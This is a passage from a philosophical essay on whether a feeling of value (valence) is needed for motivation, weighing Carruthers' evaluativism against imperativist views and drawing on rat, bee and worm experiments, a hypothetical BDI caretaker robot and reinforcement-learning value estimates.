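But "liking" is pleasure, and affect includes much more than pleasure, such as fear and miserable craving. Showing that "wanting" can occur without "liking" therefore doesn't show that it can occur without affect.

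Berridge's descriptions suggest that "wanting" may be a form of affect without pleasure. Warlow and colleagues call it positively valenced and contrast it with a negative counterpart, "fearful salience". In one of their experiments, a tone warned rats of a shock they couldn't avoid, and the laser made them freeze for longer when they heard it. The same stimulation could make a rat more attracted to one thing and more afraid of another. Berridge also says, when discussing the hidden happy and angry faces, that the test of true affect is whether it is positive or negative, a test that "wanting" seems to pass.

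Chalmers could reply that Warlow and colleagues use "positive" in a different sense from Carruthers. For Carruthers, a positively valenced state makes its object seem good, but Warlow and colleagues may mean only that the rat moves towards the rod instead of away from it. If moving towards something were enough for affect, a moth flying towards a lamp would have it. The formula for the salt lever doesn't settle whether affect is involved, because κ could stand for a feeling or for a change in the brain that involves none.

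Even if "wanting" isn't affect, it may be the wrong kind of motivation for Chalmers' purposes. His Vulcan scientist chooses experiments because she thinks they will advance science. In Berridge's terms, this is ordinary, goal-based wanting, and the experiments don't show that this kind of wanting can be separated from pleasure. The rats that craved salt were drawn to the salt lever at once, but Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments by Dickinson in which rats with the same craving didn't choose actions that had produced salt until they had tasted it again. If "wanting" were simply the goal of getting salt, we would expect both kinds of behaviour to change together.

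Carruthers has explained "wanting" in two ways. In 2018 he treated it as primitive approach behaviour, which doesn't change his account of decisions. In his draft he treated it as a goal, which means that some goals form without anticipated pleasure. The salt experiments favour the 2018 explanation. But approach behaviour doesn't seem enough to explain an addict who plans for days how to get a drug, or a rat that climbs over a new obstacle to reach a rod it can't see.

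A plausible compromise is that "wanting" is a pull that can produce a goal. The addict feels drawn to the drug, forms the goal of getting it, and then plans like anybody else. Once formed, the goal could be as free of affect as Ruth's intention to attend her meeting. Whether affect formed the goal would depend on whether the pull counts as affect. If it does, Carruthers can keep his claim that affect forms our goals, but he must give up the idea that pleasure and displeasure are the only kinds of affect that can do so.

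The separation of wanting from liking may also be unusual. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that they are normally different aspects of a single reward system. Suppose you have a one in two chance of getting some fruit juice that is worth 1 to you. The offer is then worth 0.5, and your motivation before you know the result is also 0.5. Your pleasure comes afterwards and depends on whether you get the juice. On this view, wanting and liking differ mainly in when they occur. A laser or a long addiction might still separate them, but we would learn little from such cases about how Ruth came to want a new roof.

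### When the goal comes first

Juechems and Summerfield (2019) suggest that goals often supply value, whereas so far they have seemed to need it from somewhere else. In their view, animals track the gap between their present state and the state they are aiming for, and an outcome is valuable to the extent that it narrows the gap. For example, a roofer's low quote is good news to Ruth because she wants the roof mended, but it wouldn't matter to a tenant who was moving out next week.

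McDougle and colleagues (2022) tested whether a goal can turn something worthless into a reward. They showed people pairs of unfamiliar abstract images and told them which one to treat as the goal. People learned to make the choices that led to the right image, much as they learned from winning points. Brain scans showed signals in dopamine circuits similar to those that ordinary rewards produce, and the researchers found some evidence that the prefrontal cortex helped shape these signals.

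Carruthers himself cites Juechems and Summerfield to support his claim that progress towards a goal feels good and obstacles feel bad. But on their proposal, an image is rewarding only because someone has made it the goal, so its pleasantness can't explain why the person adopted that goal. Carruthers would have to appeal to an earlier source of affect, perhaps the participants' wish to do well or to earn their fee. He needs the same reply for people who press keys to match moving dots, and the brain scans don't test it.

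Carruthers can add that an explanation of goals has to start somewhere. Juechems and Summerfield think many goals come from the body's needs, such as keeping warm and having enough energy, and natural selection presumably set these targets. Carruthers' primary reinforcers, such as food, give him a similar starting point. They might agree about most of a goal's history and still disagree about whether its earliest steps involve affect. Sweating can correct body temperature without any decision, but a person who goes indoors because the cold is unpleasant uses affect to choose an action.

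Shenhav accepts that rewards depend on goals, but he takes this as a reason to deny that goals are causes. If people chose their goals by adding up the rewards, they would already need to know which goals they had, which is circular. On his view, McDougle's participants simply expected to feel better after finding the right image than after finding the wrong one. The dopamine signals are compatible with this, though Berridge's work gives reason not to treat dopamine as a measure of pleasure. McDougle's experiment shows that an instruction can change what the brain treats as a reward. Testing whether people could pursue the image without the dopamine signals would require another experiment that blocked them but left the instruction in place.

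### Goals that people don't know they have

In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people given a puzzle containing words such as "succeed" and "achieve" then did better on other puzzles than people who had seen neutral words. Results like this once seemed good evidence that a word someone barely notices can give her a goal, and that the goal can influence what she does without her choosing it or responding affectively to the options.

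The evidence now looks much weaker. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported two failed attempts to reproduce the effect of words about achievement. A year earlier, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues had repeated another of Bargh's experiments, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. They found slower walking only when the experimenters expected it, so the experimenters may have given participants unintended cues.

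A 2016 review by Evan Weingarten and colleagues was more favourable. It combined 133 studies of how incidental words affect behaviour and found a small average effect, with little sign that unpublished failures explained it. Such estimates can still be too high if many of the studies were small or the researchers analysed their data flexibly. Some priming effects are probably real, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single famous experiment.

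The review also found stronger effects when people valued the behaviour that the words suggested, as we would expect if the words remind people of goals they already have. A student who cares about doing well may try harder after reading "achieve", but she could have formed that goal years ago through affect. For priming to count against Carruthers, the word would have to create a goal that she had no earlier reason to adopt.

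Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Hans Marien came closer to testing this in 2008, again with a handgrip. They flashed words about exertion too briefly for people to see. People shown these words began to squeeze sooner, but they put in extra effort only if pleasant words had appeared along with the hidden ones. The hidden words alone seem to have prepared people to squeeze without motivating them to work harder at it. If this result holds up, it gives Carruthers some of the evidence he needs about how goals form.

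## Why a feeling of value would move someone when a belief about value does not

In the handgrip experiment, pleasant words got people to squeeze harder. It isn't obvious why pleasantness would motivate people if a belief that something is worth doing does not. Carruthers is an evaluativist: he thinks valence represents its object as good or bad. The pleasure of eating an apple, for example, represents the apple as good. But Daniel's belief that kindness to insects is good also represents something as good, and Carruthers thinks Daniel could hold that belief and still drown the beetle. If the feeling and the belief have nearly the same content, something else must explain why only the feeling would move him.

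The feeling and Daniel's belief differ a little in content, but that can't explain why only the feeling would move someone. Carruthers thinks valence represents adaptive value, which is roughly how far something tends to help or harm a creature's survival and reproduction, while Daniel's belief is about ethics. Yet a biologist can also have a belief about adaptive value, such as that sugar helped our ancestors to survive, without having any urge to eat sugar.

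### A sense of more and less

A feeling of value also differs from a belief about value in its format. Carruthers compares valence to the sense of number that people share with many animals. Even a creature with no concept of number can see, without counting, that one tree has more apples than another. Similarly, he thinks, a creature can have an impression that one thing is better than another without a concept of goodness. Valence is an analogue representation, meaning that its strength varies with the amount of value, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature.

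Valence comes in degrees, which makes it useful for decisions. The belief that a hot bath and a walk would both be good doesn't settle which to choose, but feeling how pleasant each would be might. Beliefs can also come in degrees, though. Ruth may believe that mending the roof matters about twice as much as mending the lift. And your impression that one tree has more apples than another has the same graded format as valence, yet it won't move you unless you want apples. So the format may explain why a brain would use valence to make decisions, but it doesn't explain why valence motivates.

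A feeling of value might move someone because of how it feels. Some philosophers, including Carolyn Morillo and Aaron Smuts, hold that pleasure is a quality of experience that is attractive in itself. But if unconscious pleasure can influence what people choose, as Carruthers thinks, how it feels can't be what moves them in those cases.

*Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes* proposes that feeling that something is good differs from believing it in the attitude involved. Believing that it will rain and dreading that it will rain have the same content but are different attitudes. On this theory, a felt attitude for or against something represents it as good or bad. That may better describe what it is like to feel that something is good, but the theory would still need to explain why this attitude leads to action when belief doesn't.

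### Which states the decision system uses

Carruthers' account of the brain suggests that a feeling of value moves someone because the system that selects actions uses valence. The orbitofrontal cortex attaches valence to an imagined outcome. Neighbouring regions combine this with the likelihood of the outcome and the effort of getting it, and other parts of the frontal lobes select among the competing options. On his view, a belief about value can affect the result only by changing the valence.

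Representing value is still part of the explanation. According to Carruthers, valence came to guide decisions because it carried information about what was good or bad for the creature, just as an engineer connects a smoke detector to the sprinklers because it detects smoke. Daniel's belief would be like a second detector that may detect smoke equally well but won't turn the sprinklers on because it isn't connected to them.

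### "More of me", "less of me"

Imperativists think that valence moves people because it is a command. In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019) argue that an unpleasant experience contains the command "less of me!" and a pleasant one contains "more of me!". "Me" refers to that kind of experience, not to the person having it. Martínez (2022) explains that this command is about the state that contains it, whereas in another version one mental state commands the person not to have a different one. Martínez prefers commands about the world, such as "get less of this damage in the back".

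Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *Loopy regulations*, give the example of morning coffee. The pleasure of tasting it gets you to drink more, which gives you another pleasant taste. If valence is a command, it seems easy to explain why the pleasure gets you to drink and a belief doesn't, since a command like "close the door!" is meant to get something done, unlike a statement like "the door is closed".

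Barlassina (2020) also argues in *Beyond good and bad* that things can seem good without feeling pleasant. In one example, a hungry woman who has forgotten her wallet looks at a cake in a shop window. The cake looks wonderful to her, but her desire for it is unpleasant. In another, a saint is proud of having saved a village, but her pride is unpleasant because she thinks a servant of God should be humble.

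Carruthers replies that the person who can't have the cake and the saint are each responding to more than one thing. The cake seems good, but being unable to have it seems bad. Similarly, the saint's deeds seem good to her, but her pride in them seems bad. Barlassina had anticipated this reply about the saint and objected that she would then have mixed feelings, whereas she feels no pleasure at all. But his saint is hypothetical, and it is reasonable to suspect that a real one would have mixed feelings.

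His example of a man who wakes up miserable about nothing in particular is harder to answer. Carruthers says that nothing seems good to depressed people, and that this itself seems bad to them. That is plausible once the man has noticed that he no longer enjoys his favourite music, but he seems to have been miserable before he noticed anything.

Carruthers also worries more generally that "more of me" leads back to the motivational hedonism he rejects. He asks how someone could then die for a revolution she won't live to enjoy. Barlassina answers that people who make such sacrifices often identify with their group so closely that its survival seems like their own, citing research on insurgents and religious fundamentalists. This may be true of them, but it is a less convincing explanation of why someone would risk her life to save a stranger.

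### Three objections to commands

Carruthers thinks an instruction to act should lie in the brain networks that plan movements or hold goals, but valence lies elsewhere. Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, reply that valence is a different kind of command. "Less of this!" doesn't specify any movement, so it needn't be in a region that plans them. It isn't an intention either. An exhausted marathon runner's discomfort commands her to have less of it, but she still intends to finish.

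This is a good answer to the objection about the brain, but it weakens one attraction of imperativism, which was that it made valence move people directly. If the runner can receive the command without intending to obey it, she still has to decide to obey, or at least fail to resist, before she acts. The influence of valence then looks about as indirect as Carruthers says it is.

He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents and say they couldn't help looking. If the unpleasantness of the sight were the command "less of me!", it ought to make them look away. For an evaluativist, bad things attract attention because they are important to know about. The objection works best against Barlassina and Khan Hayward, because looking away is the quickest way to have less of the experience. Martínez can say that watching a danger is often the best way to get less of it. Any imperativist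 could add that curiosity also motivates people to look, and that some people do look away.

Carruthers' remaining objection is that commands are unnecessary. An imperativist can say that an unexpectedly good apple raises the expected strength of the command "more of me!", but the change in the value stored for apples seems to explain the learning by itself. Commands seem equally unnecessary for explaining choice, which scientists usually model as a comparison of values. Martínez and Barlassina answer that "value" in these models is a technical term for whatever measures a person's preferences, and that a preference need not be a judgement that something is good. They seem right that the use of this word does not decide between evaluativism and imperativism. The objection shows at most that evaluativism is simpler, and only if it can explain motivation without adding anything.

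### What makes a state a command?

Martínez and Barlassina think a feeling of value can't move someone just by indicating that something is good. If the pleasure of coffee did only that, they argue, you would need some further motive to drink it. In their view, indicative states are involved in thinking, while imperatival states motivate action.

To show that valence belongs to the second group, they propose two rules of thumb for telling commands from descriptions. First, a state is a description if it carries more information about the world than about what the person will do, and a command if the reverse is true. Second, a state is more likely to be a command if it occurs late in the process leading from the senses to behaviour. By both tests, seeing a tree is a description and the brain's instruction to move a hand is a command.

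They apply these tests to Mower's 1976 study of temperature. Warmth was pleasant to people whose bodies were too cold and unpleasant to people whose bodies were too hot. If you know only that someone finds the temperature pleasant, you can't work out how warm she or her surroundings are, but you can predict that she will try to stay where she is. The pleasantness also arises late, after the brain has combined information about both temperatures.

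An evaluativist will say that the pleasantness represents something more complicated, namely that this temperature is good for this body. Martínez and Barlassina object that this lumps together two unrelated conditions, a cold body in warm surroundings and a hot body in cool ones. But in both conditions the surroundings bring the body back towards its normal temperature, and that seems a perfectly good thing for a feeling to represent.

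Their example of a choice between an apple and a glass of water has a similar weakness. The numbers show how pleasant it is to imagine each option:

| | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | +5 | −1 |
| Water | +1 | +10 |

Anyone who knows how pleasant the chooser finds each option can predict her choice, so Martínez and Barlassina conclude that valence is highly informative about behaviour. But the same person can also tell whether the chooser is hungry or thirsty, since the apple scores +5 only for someone who is hungry. If hunger and thirst are equally likely, the scores carry exactly one bit of information about the chooser's condition and one bit about her choice. By Martínez and Barlassina's own test, such a state is both a description and a command, which philosophers call a pushmi-pullyu representation.

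They admit that the table is simplified. In real life, valence also depends on things like a person's patience and her attitude to risk, so it is a poorer guide to any single factor. But the link between valence and behaviour is also weaker in real life, because someone who finds the thought of water very pleasant may still not drink it if she is fasting.

Even if the tests show that valence is a command, they don't explain why it moves anyone. On this theory, a state counts as a command largely because it is close to behaviour and carries information about it. Calling valence a command therefore mostly restates that it is well connected to action, so it can't also explain the connection. Even a soldier who understands an order may not obey it. Something has to carry out the order, just as something has to act on Carruthers' representations of value.

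### Feeling bad and doing nothing

So far both sides have assumed that valence motivates people. In *Moral motivation and the affective appeal*, Corns and Cowan (2021) deny that it has to. They are replying to philosophers who defend motivational internalism by saying that moral judgements involve emotions and that emotions motivate. In *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, Corns argues that unpleasantness and motivational force can each occur without the other.

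Wang describes Corns and Cowan's example of a person who always feels guilty after a night out, but knows she has done nothing wrong and isn't moved by the guilt. In another of their examples, a person has seen so much terrible news that she despairs of the world and can't bring herself to campaign for anything. Corns and Cowan also use Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking". Drugs that block dopamine reduce addicts' craving for amphetamine, but not how pleasurable they rate it.

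The everyday examples are not decisive, because the guilty person may have a slight urge to apologise that she has learned to ignore, and the despairing one may care as much as ever but think that campaigning is hopeless. The evidence about addicts is harder to explain away, although it shows only that pleasure and craving can vary separately. Carruthers can accept all of this fairly easily, because if valence moves people by influencing their decisions, it needn't move someone who has no decision to make or has already decided.

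Wang replies that emotions motivate because they are action tendencies, states that prepare the body for actions that serve some goal. In an example from Daniel Shargel and Jesse Prinz, a swimmer realises she has gone too far out, and her fear mobilises her body for a strenuous swim that wouldn't have seemed possible a moment before. Prinz had earlier explained how fear motivates by appealing to an inner marker meaning "less of this!", much as an imperativist would, but he later gave the main role to these bodily changes.

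This is a good defence of the claim that emotions motivate, but it succeeds by attributing the motivation to something other than pleasantness or unpleasantness (valence). Carruthers also separates the urge to act from valence. If the urge makes the swimmer act, her action is no evidence that the unpleasantness was needed, and a creature might have had the same urge without it.

### Why take a painkiller?

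Another advantage of Barlassina and Khan Hayward's theory is that it explains why people take painkillers. If the pain in your ankle represents only the ankle as bad, it should motivate you to treat the ankle. A painkiller doesn't treat the injury, but it does reduce the pain, which is what the command "less of me!" demands.

Matthew Kinakin thinks representationalists cannot easily explain why a feeling of value would move someone when a belief about value does not. Representationalism is the view that how an experience feels consists entirely in what it represents. If that is true, experiences are transparent, meaning that when you try to attend to your experience of tasting honey, you find only the sweetness of the honey.

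In *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, Kinakin (2026) argues that this view conflicts with another popular view, that an experience is pleasant, or its pleasantness motivates you, because you want that very experience. To get what you want in the relevant way, you would have to be directly aware of the experience itself, and transparency rules this out. The argument doesn't apply to Carruthers' account of pleasure, since he explains desire by pleasure and not the other way round.

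A companion paper, *Why Intentionalists Can't Take Painkillers*, comes closer to Carruthers. Kinakin argues that a transparent experience can't represent itself either, which would rule out "less of me!" as well. He then considers whether people take painkillers because they judge that their pain is bad. A representationalist who has given up the desire and says this instead must hold that a value belief can motivate people by itself, which Carruthers denies.

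Carruthers would probably say that people can respond with displeasure to the fact that they are in pain, as the saint does to her pride. Kinakin would object that this makes one experience the object of another. But people also take painkillers before going to the dentist, when they are not yet in pain. They are moved by the thought of pain, so acting to avoid an experience doesn't always require inspecting it. Kinakin could answer that this doesn't explain why a present pain moves people, and a strict representationalist does seem to need an explanation.

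### Could belief be connected to action?

If valence motivates because of how it is connected to decision-making, then Daniel's belief fails to move him because the human decision system takes its values from valence, not because of anything in the belief itself. The patients who called a deck bad and kept choosing from it may show how much human choice depends on the brain's connections, but they can't show that every mind must be connected the same way.

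When Ruth weighed going to the meeting against staying in, for example, the 20 for a dry ceiling and the 1 for the effort were, on Carruthers' account, degrees of valence. Suppose they had instead been stored beliefs about how much a dry ceiling and the effort matter. The sum would have been the same, and a decision system that used those beliefs would have sent her downstairs. Whether a value belief can move an agent would then depend on the agent's architecture (how the parts of its mind are connected), and in particular on which states its action-selecting part uses.

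Carruthers can accept that a belief about value could move some possible mind to act without affect, because he limited his claim to beings like us. His argument therefore doesn't show that every possible agent needs affect. But this possibility doesn't support the view that Ruth's belief moved her, since such a mind needn't be human.

By "valence", Carruthers means more than any state the decision system uses as a measure of value. In his sense, valence also guides attention and learning, and all affective states share it. A stored estimate could supply the 20 without having any of these features. If we called every state used as a measure of value "valence", it would be true by definition that only valence moves us.

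One could also argue that the estimate is too closely tied to action to count as a belief. It might be partly a command by Martínez and Barlassina's tests. But Holton argued that one state can be correct or incorrect depending on the facts and also dispose someone to act. Whatever we call the estimate, an agent with this architecture would act on its estimate of what was good without needing affect.

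Suppose instead that the imperativists are right and only commands move people. Martínez and Barlassina say that the commands in valence are just some of the states that push us towards action. Ruth's intention to go downstairs is another. Their view therefore implies that action needs a command, but not that the command has to be pleasant or unpleasant. For Barlassina and Khan Hayward, an experience is unpleasant because it contains the command "less of me!", so a creature that has such an experience has affect. But the command "get the roof mended!" isn't about an experience, and it could move Ruth just as well.

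The point is harder to avoid in Martínez's version. If the command "less of this!" can be about damage to a back, it can presumably be about water coming through a ceiling. Ruth's calm intention to stop the leak seems to have that content, yet it needn't be unpleasant. Martínez would have to say what else makes a command a feeling, and Ruth's intention could apparently move her without that extra element.

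## Animals, planning programs and learning systems

Two agents could hold the same value belief and yet only one of them act on it, if they select their actions differently. It is therefore useful to examine agents whose designs differ from Ruth's. For each, it helps to ask which state selects its actions, where its goals come from, and whether anything in it counts as valence.

### Weighing sugar against heat

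Carruthers ascribes valence to nearly every creature that can learn what is good or bad for it, including many insects and snails. He also doubts that prospection is unique to humans, since some birds can plan several steps ahead when they can't see everything the plan requires.

If he is right, a bee may form its goals much as he thinks Ruth does. But learning alone is weak evidence of valence, because an animal might change its behaviour after a reward without finding anything pleasant. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that animals weigh good things against bad ones. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reviews many of these experiments. In one, thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. They drank a little more with each small increase in the warmth of the tunnel or the sweetness of the drink. Michel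 Cabanac, one of the researchers, concluded that the rats were converting cold and sweetness into a common currency of feeling. Hermit crabs make a similar trade-off. They leave their shells if researchers give them electric shocks, but it takes a higher voltage to drive them out of a shell they like, or out of any shell when they can smell a predator.

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, gave bees a choice of four feeders. Two always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 40 per cent for some bees and 30, 20 or 10 per cent for others. When the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C, bees that could get equally sweet food elsewhere made about 30 per cent of their visits to the hot feeders, down from half. Bees that could get only weaker sugar elsewhere were more willing to put up with the heat.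 Each pair of feeders had its own colour. The bees landed on a feeder and left without drinking about 2.5 times on average on their first trip, but about once on their last. They seem to have learned to choose feeders by colour or position, before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar.

We would expect this if a bee stored a value for each colour that took account of both sugar and heat. But much simpler mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. Brown and Birch describe wasps that lay their eggs in caterpillars and must decide when to leave one patch for another. In some species, the chance of leaving depends on how many caterpillars the wasp has met in the current patch. This rule works well on average without requiring the wasp to weigh anything.

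The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, but it also seems to balance risks. It is more likely to cross a harmful strip of copper solution if the smell of food on the other side is strong, if the copper is weak, or if it hasn't eaten for a few hours. Such a decision sometimes involves only three neurons. Two detect chemicals, and the third combines their signals for and against going forward. The worm has valence if any signal for or against an action counts as valence. But Carruthers thinks valence makes its object seem good or bad, and although the smell of food attracts the worm, Brown and Birch find no sign that the worm represents the food.

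Brown and Birch ask which animals have conscious feelings. They think the trade-offs made by rats, crabs and bees provide some evidence of feeling, but that the worm's provide none. Carruthers' argument doesn't require conscious feeling, since he thinks valence can be unconscious, but it does require valence to be operating when the animal decides, or at least when it forms its goal. One mechanism Brown and Birch list is a habit shaped by past feelings, which can later run without any feeling. For example, a bee might fly to the yellow feeder today only because the pink one burned it yesterday.

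They also discuss Brown's worry that valence isn't much use for weighing options. Pain grabs attention, and people in pain take more risks and care more about immediate relief. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would probably think more clearly if they had only the scans to go on and weren't also in pain. This counts against the idea that valence accurately measures the value of every option. It is less of a problem for Carruthers, who also thinks valence attracts attention, because an animal can use valence to compare options even if it distorts their value.

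Other experiments test for something more like a mood. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe bees that had learned that one colour meant sugar and another didn't. Bees that then got an unexpected drop of sugar flew more quickly to a colour in between. A later test, described in *Shared feelings?* (2026), makes it unlikely that the sugar just made them livelier. Bees learned that one colour meant a rich drink on the right of a maze and another meant a weaker drink on the left. When shown an ambiguous colour, bees that had just had some sugar tended to choose the side where they had learned to expect the richer drink, whereas being livelier wouldn't have made them favour either side.

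A state caused by one reward that changes how an animal judges something else looks more like affect than a stored value for one colour does. But behaviour that suggests affect can be misleading. Animals that have had repeated shocks they couldn't escape often stop trying to escape even when they can, which looks like despair. Chittka and colleagues point out that researchers have produced the same "learned helplessness" in headless cockroaches. The effects of drugs may be better evidence. Crayfish avoid light after electric shocks, and *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (2026) reports that drugs that relieve anxiety in people abolish this effect. This suggests that the crayfish's state is chemically similar to anxiety, though it may not feel like anxiety.

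Bees, at least, probably choose using a graded signal that learning can change and that influences several kinds of choice. Carruthers would call that signal valence. But none of these experiments removed the signal while the bees were forming a goal, so we don't know whether a bee could form a goal without it.

### A robot with a bucket

Engineers have built programs that act on stored goals without anything like this signal. Many follow a design that grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. Bratman noticed that people don't have time to keep reconsidering everything, so they settle on a plan and then think mostly about how to carry it out. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this into an outline for a program whose plans limit how much further reasoning it does. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI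 Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff worked out a logic in which intentions have equal status with beliefs and desires. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working program of this type dates from 1987.

Suppose Ruth's building buys a caretaker robot with this design. It believes that the top landing is dry and that there is a bucket in the basement. Its "desires" are to keep the landing dry and to deliver parcels. One morning the roof leaks, and the program goes through its loop:

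1. It checks for new events. A sensor reports water on the landing, so the robot updates its belief.
2. It looks through its stored plans for any that now apply, and finds three: fetch the bucket, phone the roofer, or deliver a parcel to flat 6.
3. It chooses among them by a rule that its designers wrote. The rule puts leaks before parcels and quick remedies before slow ones, so the robot chooses the bucket.
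4. It adds fetching the bucket to its list of intentions.
5. It carries out the next step of the plan, which is to go to the lift.
6. It returns to the first step.

If the lift is broken, the robot updates its beliefs and takes the stairs. If another parcel arrives, it doesn't compare the parcel with the leak, because it has already settled on fetching the bucket. Somewhat similarly, Carruthers says that Ruth's active plan suppresses its rivals when she is on the stairs. The robot shows that such a mechanism can be enough to carry out an intention, but not that Ruth's brain relies on it.

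The nearest thing to valence in the robot is the rule that ranks leaks above parcels. The rule helps to select actions, but experience doesn't change it, and it doesn't draw the robot's attention to anything. The robot therefore seems to act without affect, and it also acquired its goals without affect. Carruthers' claim is about an agent's own affect, so the designers' affect doesn't count, even if they chose the robot's goals because they disliked leaks. If someone else's affect were enough, a goal that Ruth's parents gave her could depend on affect even if she had never felt anything.

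### Motivated, or only described that way?

Rao and Georgeff call a program's desires its "motivational" state, but a label proves nothing. Programmers could have called the same list "tasks".

Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if ascribing one helps us predict or understand what it does. It helps to say that a chess program wants to capture your queen, but not that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right. Our robot easily passes this test, but so does a bacterium that swims away from poison.

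The robot has more than the minimum, because its goals and beliefs are separate states that engineers can change one at a time. If they delete the goal of keeping the landing dry, the robot will ignore the leak, and if they change only its belief about where the bucket is, it will look somewhere else. The description therefore picks out states that cause the behaviour. It also fits Smith's account of a motivating reason, since the goal persists when the landing is wet and leads the robot to dry the landing.

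A wet landing doesn't bother the robot, which is a good reason to deny that it has affective desires. This counts against the robot's being motivated only if motivation requires affect, which is the point in dispute. I think we should say that the robot doesn't care but is motivated in a thin sense.

### Motives with no reward behind them

The robot's designers gave it all its goals. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI, argued that a system can also be designed to generate new motives that don't depend on reward.

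Sloman describes a mechanism like a reflex that produces a motive instead of a movement. When the agent perceives a certain kind of thing, the mechanism adds a new goal to the agent's store. The agent then plans how to achieve that goal without getting or expecting a reward for doing so. This conflicts with the common assumption that an agent pursues something only because it is rewarding or because the agent expects it to lead to a reward. Natural selection could favour such a mechanism if the resulting behaviour tended to be useful, even if the animal never knew why. For example, a kitten that chases string will be better at catching mice later, whether or not it enjoys the chase.

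Bumblebees may be an example. Chittka and colleagues describe bees that kept returning to an area where they could roll small balls, although they got no sugar for it. They think the activity must be rewarding in itself, because the bees had no other incentive. If Sloman is right, this doesn't follow, because seeing a ball might just give a young bee the goal of rolling it. Chittka and colleagues may still be right, but they would need evidence of enjoyment beyond the bees' return.

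Replying that achieving the goal is the bee's reward doesn't explain what caused the goal if "reward" means only getting what one was after. In that sense, every successful action has a reward by definition.

Sloman's argument points to a gap in Carruthers' case, which assumes that a human goal must come from affect if it doesn't come from a belief. People might also get goals from mechanisms like the ones Sloman describes. Perhaps we are built so that an experimenter's polite request becomes a goal unless we have a reason to refuse. Sloman shows that this design is possible. Psychologists would have to find out whether humans have it, but the experiments in which people adopted a researcher's goal don't rule it out.

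### Reward, value and prediction error

Many learning programs do have rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the program receives after it acts, and the designers decide what earns it. The program also keeps a value estimate for each situation, which is its prediction of the total reward that will follow. A prediction error is the difference between that estimate and what the program has just found out. The usual rule is:

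error = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present one)

new value = old value + α × error

Here γ makes later rewards count for slightly less, and α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose a simulated bee gives a blue feeder a value of 4. It lands there and gets a reward of 10, with nothing after it. The error is 10 + 0 − 4 = 6. If α is 0.1, the new value is 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. On the next visit the error is 5.4, so the estimate rises more slowly as it approaches 10. If the feeder is empty, the error is negative and the estimate falls.

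The same rule gives value to things that bring no reward themselves. If a corridor with a value of 0 leads to the feeder and γ is 0.9, the error when the simulated bee goes through the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 4.6 − 0 = 4.14. The corridor's value then rises to about 0.41, and the bee starts to favour it.

Brains may learn in a similar way. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) describes work from the 1990s by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who found that most of the dopamine neurons they recorded in monkeys behaved like the error in this rule. The neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, fired as usual after an expected one, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive.

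Insects certainly learn what is worth approaching, but it is less clear that they do so by comparing what they get with what they expected. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, explains that this kind of learning should produce a distinctive effect called blocking. If one smell already tells an animal that sugar is coming, the animal should learn nothing about a second smell presented with the first, because there is no error left to learn from. Experiments with bees and flies haven't shown blocking reliably, although crickets do show it when the two signals involve different senses.

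### Is any of these numbers valence?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses ideas from reinforcement learning to explain both brains and AI systems that work like them. His *Valence & Normativity* describes valence as a number that one part of the brain assigns to whatever another part is thinking. If someone thinks "I'm going to get up" and the thought has positive valence, it stays in mind and they probably get up. If its valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another, which probably involves staying in bed. The brain learns from experience to guess these numbers, but innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry, can overrule a guess. In a learning program, the guess roughly corresponds to a value estimate and the innate drive to the part that hands out rewards.

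There is a strong case for applying the word "valence" to programs too, especially on Carruthers' account. A learning program can have states that play the roles he gives to valence in choice and learning, and he doesn't require such states to be conscious. Its designers choose its rewards, a role that natural selection plays for us.

But Carruthers also says that valence represents adaptive value, and a chess program doesn't survive or reproduce, so nothing can have adaptive value for it. One could reply that the program's value estimates represent what is good for winning, which is what it was built to do. They would then represent value, but perhaps not the kind that Carruthers thinks all affective states represent.

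Byrnes' definition raises a different problem because it almost guarantees that any agent of this sort acts on valence. Suppose Ruth hears rain coming in through an open window and gets out of her warm bed to shut it. Since the thought of getting up won, it had positive valence in Byrnes' sense, however unpleasant it was. A Vulcan might have valence in this sense too. Byrnes may have described something important about how brains choose, but showing that people always act on his kind of valence wouldn't show that they need affect.

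The different functions of valence can also be separated. Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons in regulating innate and learned behaviors*, used light to activate a whole group of reward neurons in fruit flies. When they did this in the presence of a smell, the flies later preferred that smell, as if it had come with sugar. But the flies seemed to dislike the activation while it was happening. They avoided the lit areas, fed less, and walked faster, much as flies do when they taste something bitter.

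The researchers think the neurons activate their target cells directly, which drives the fly away, and also change those cells' connections, which makes the smell attractive later. Switching on the whole group at once is unnatural, and smaller groups of these neurons taught flies to like a smell without putting them off at the time. Even so, the result shows that a signal can teach an animal that something is good without making it seem good now. We therefore can't determine whether affect moves an animal to act just by finding its teaching signal.

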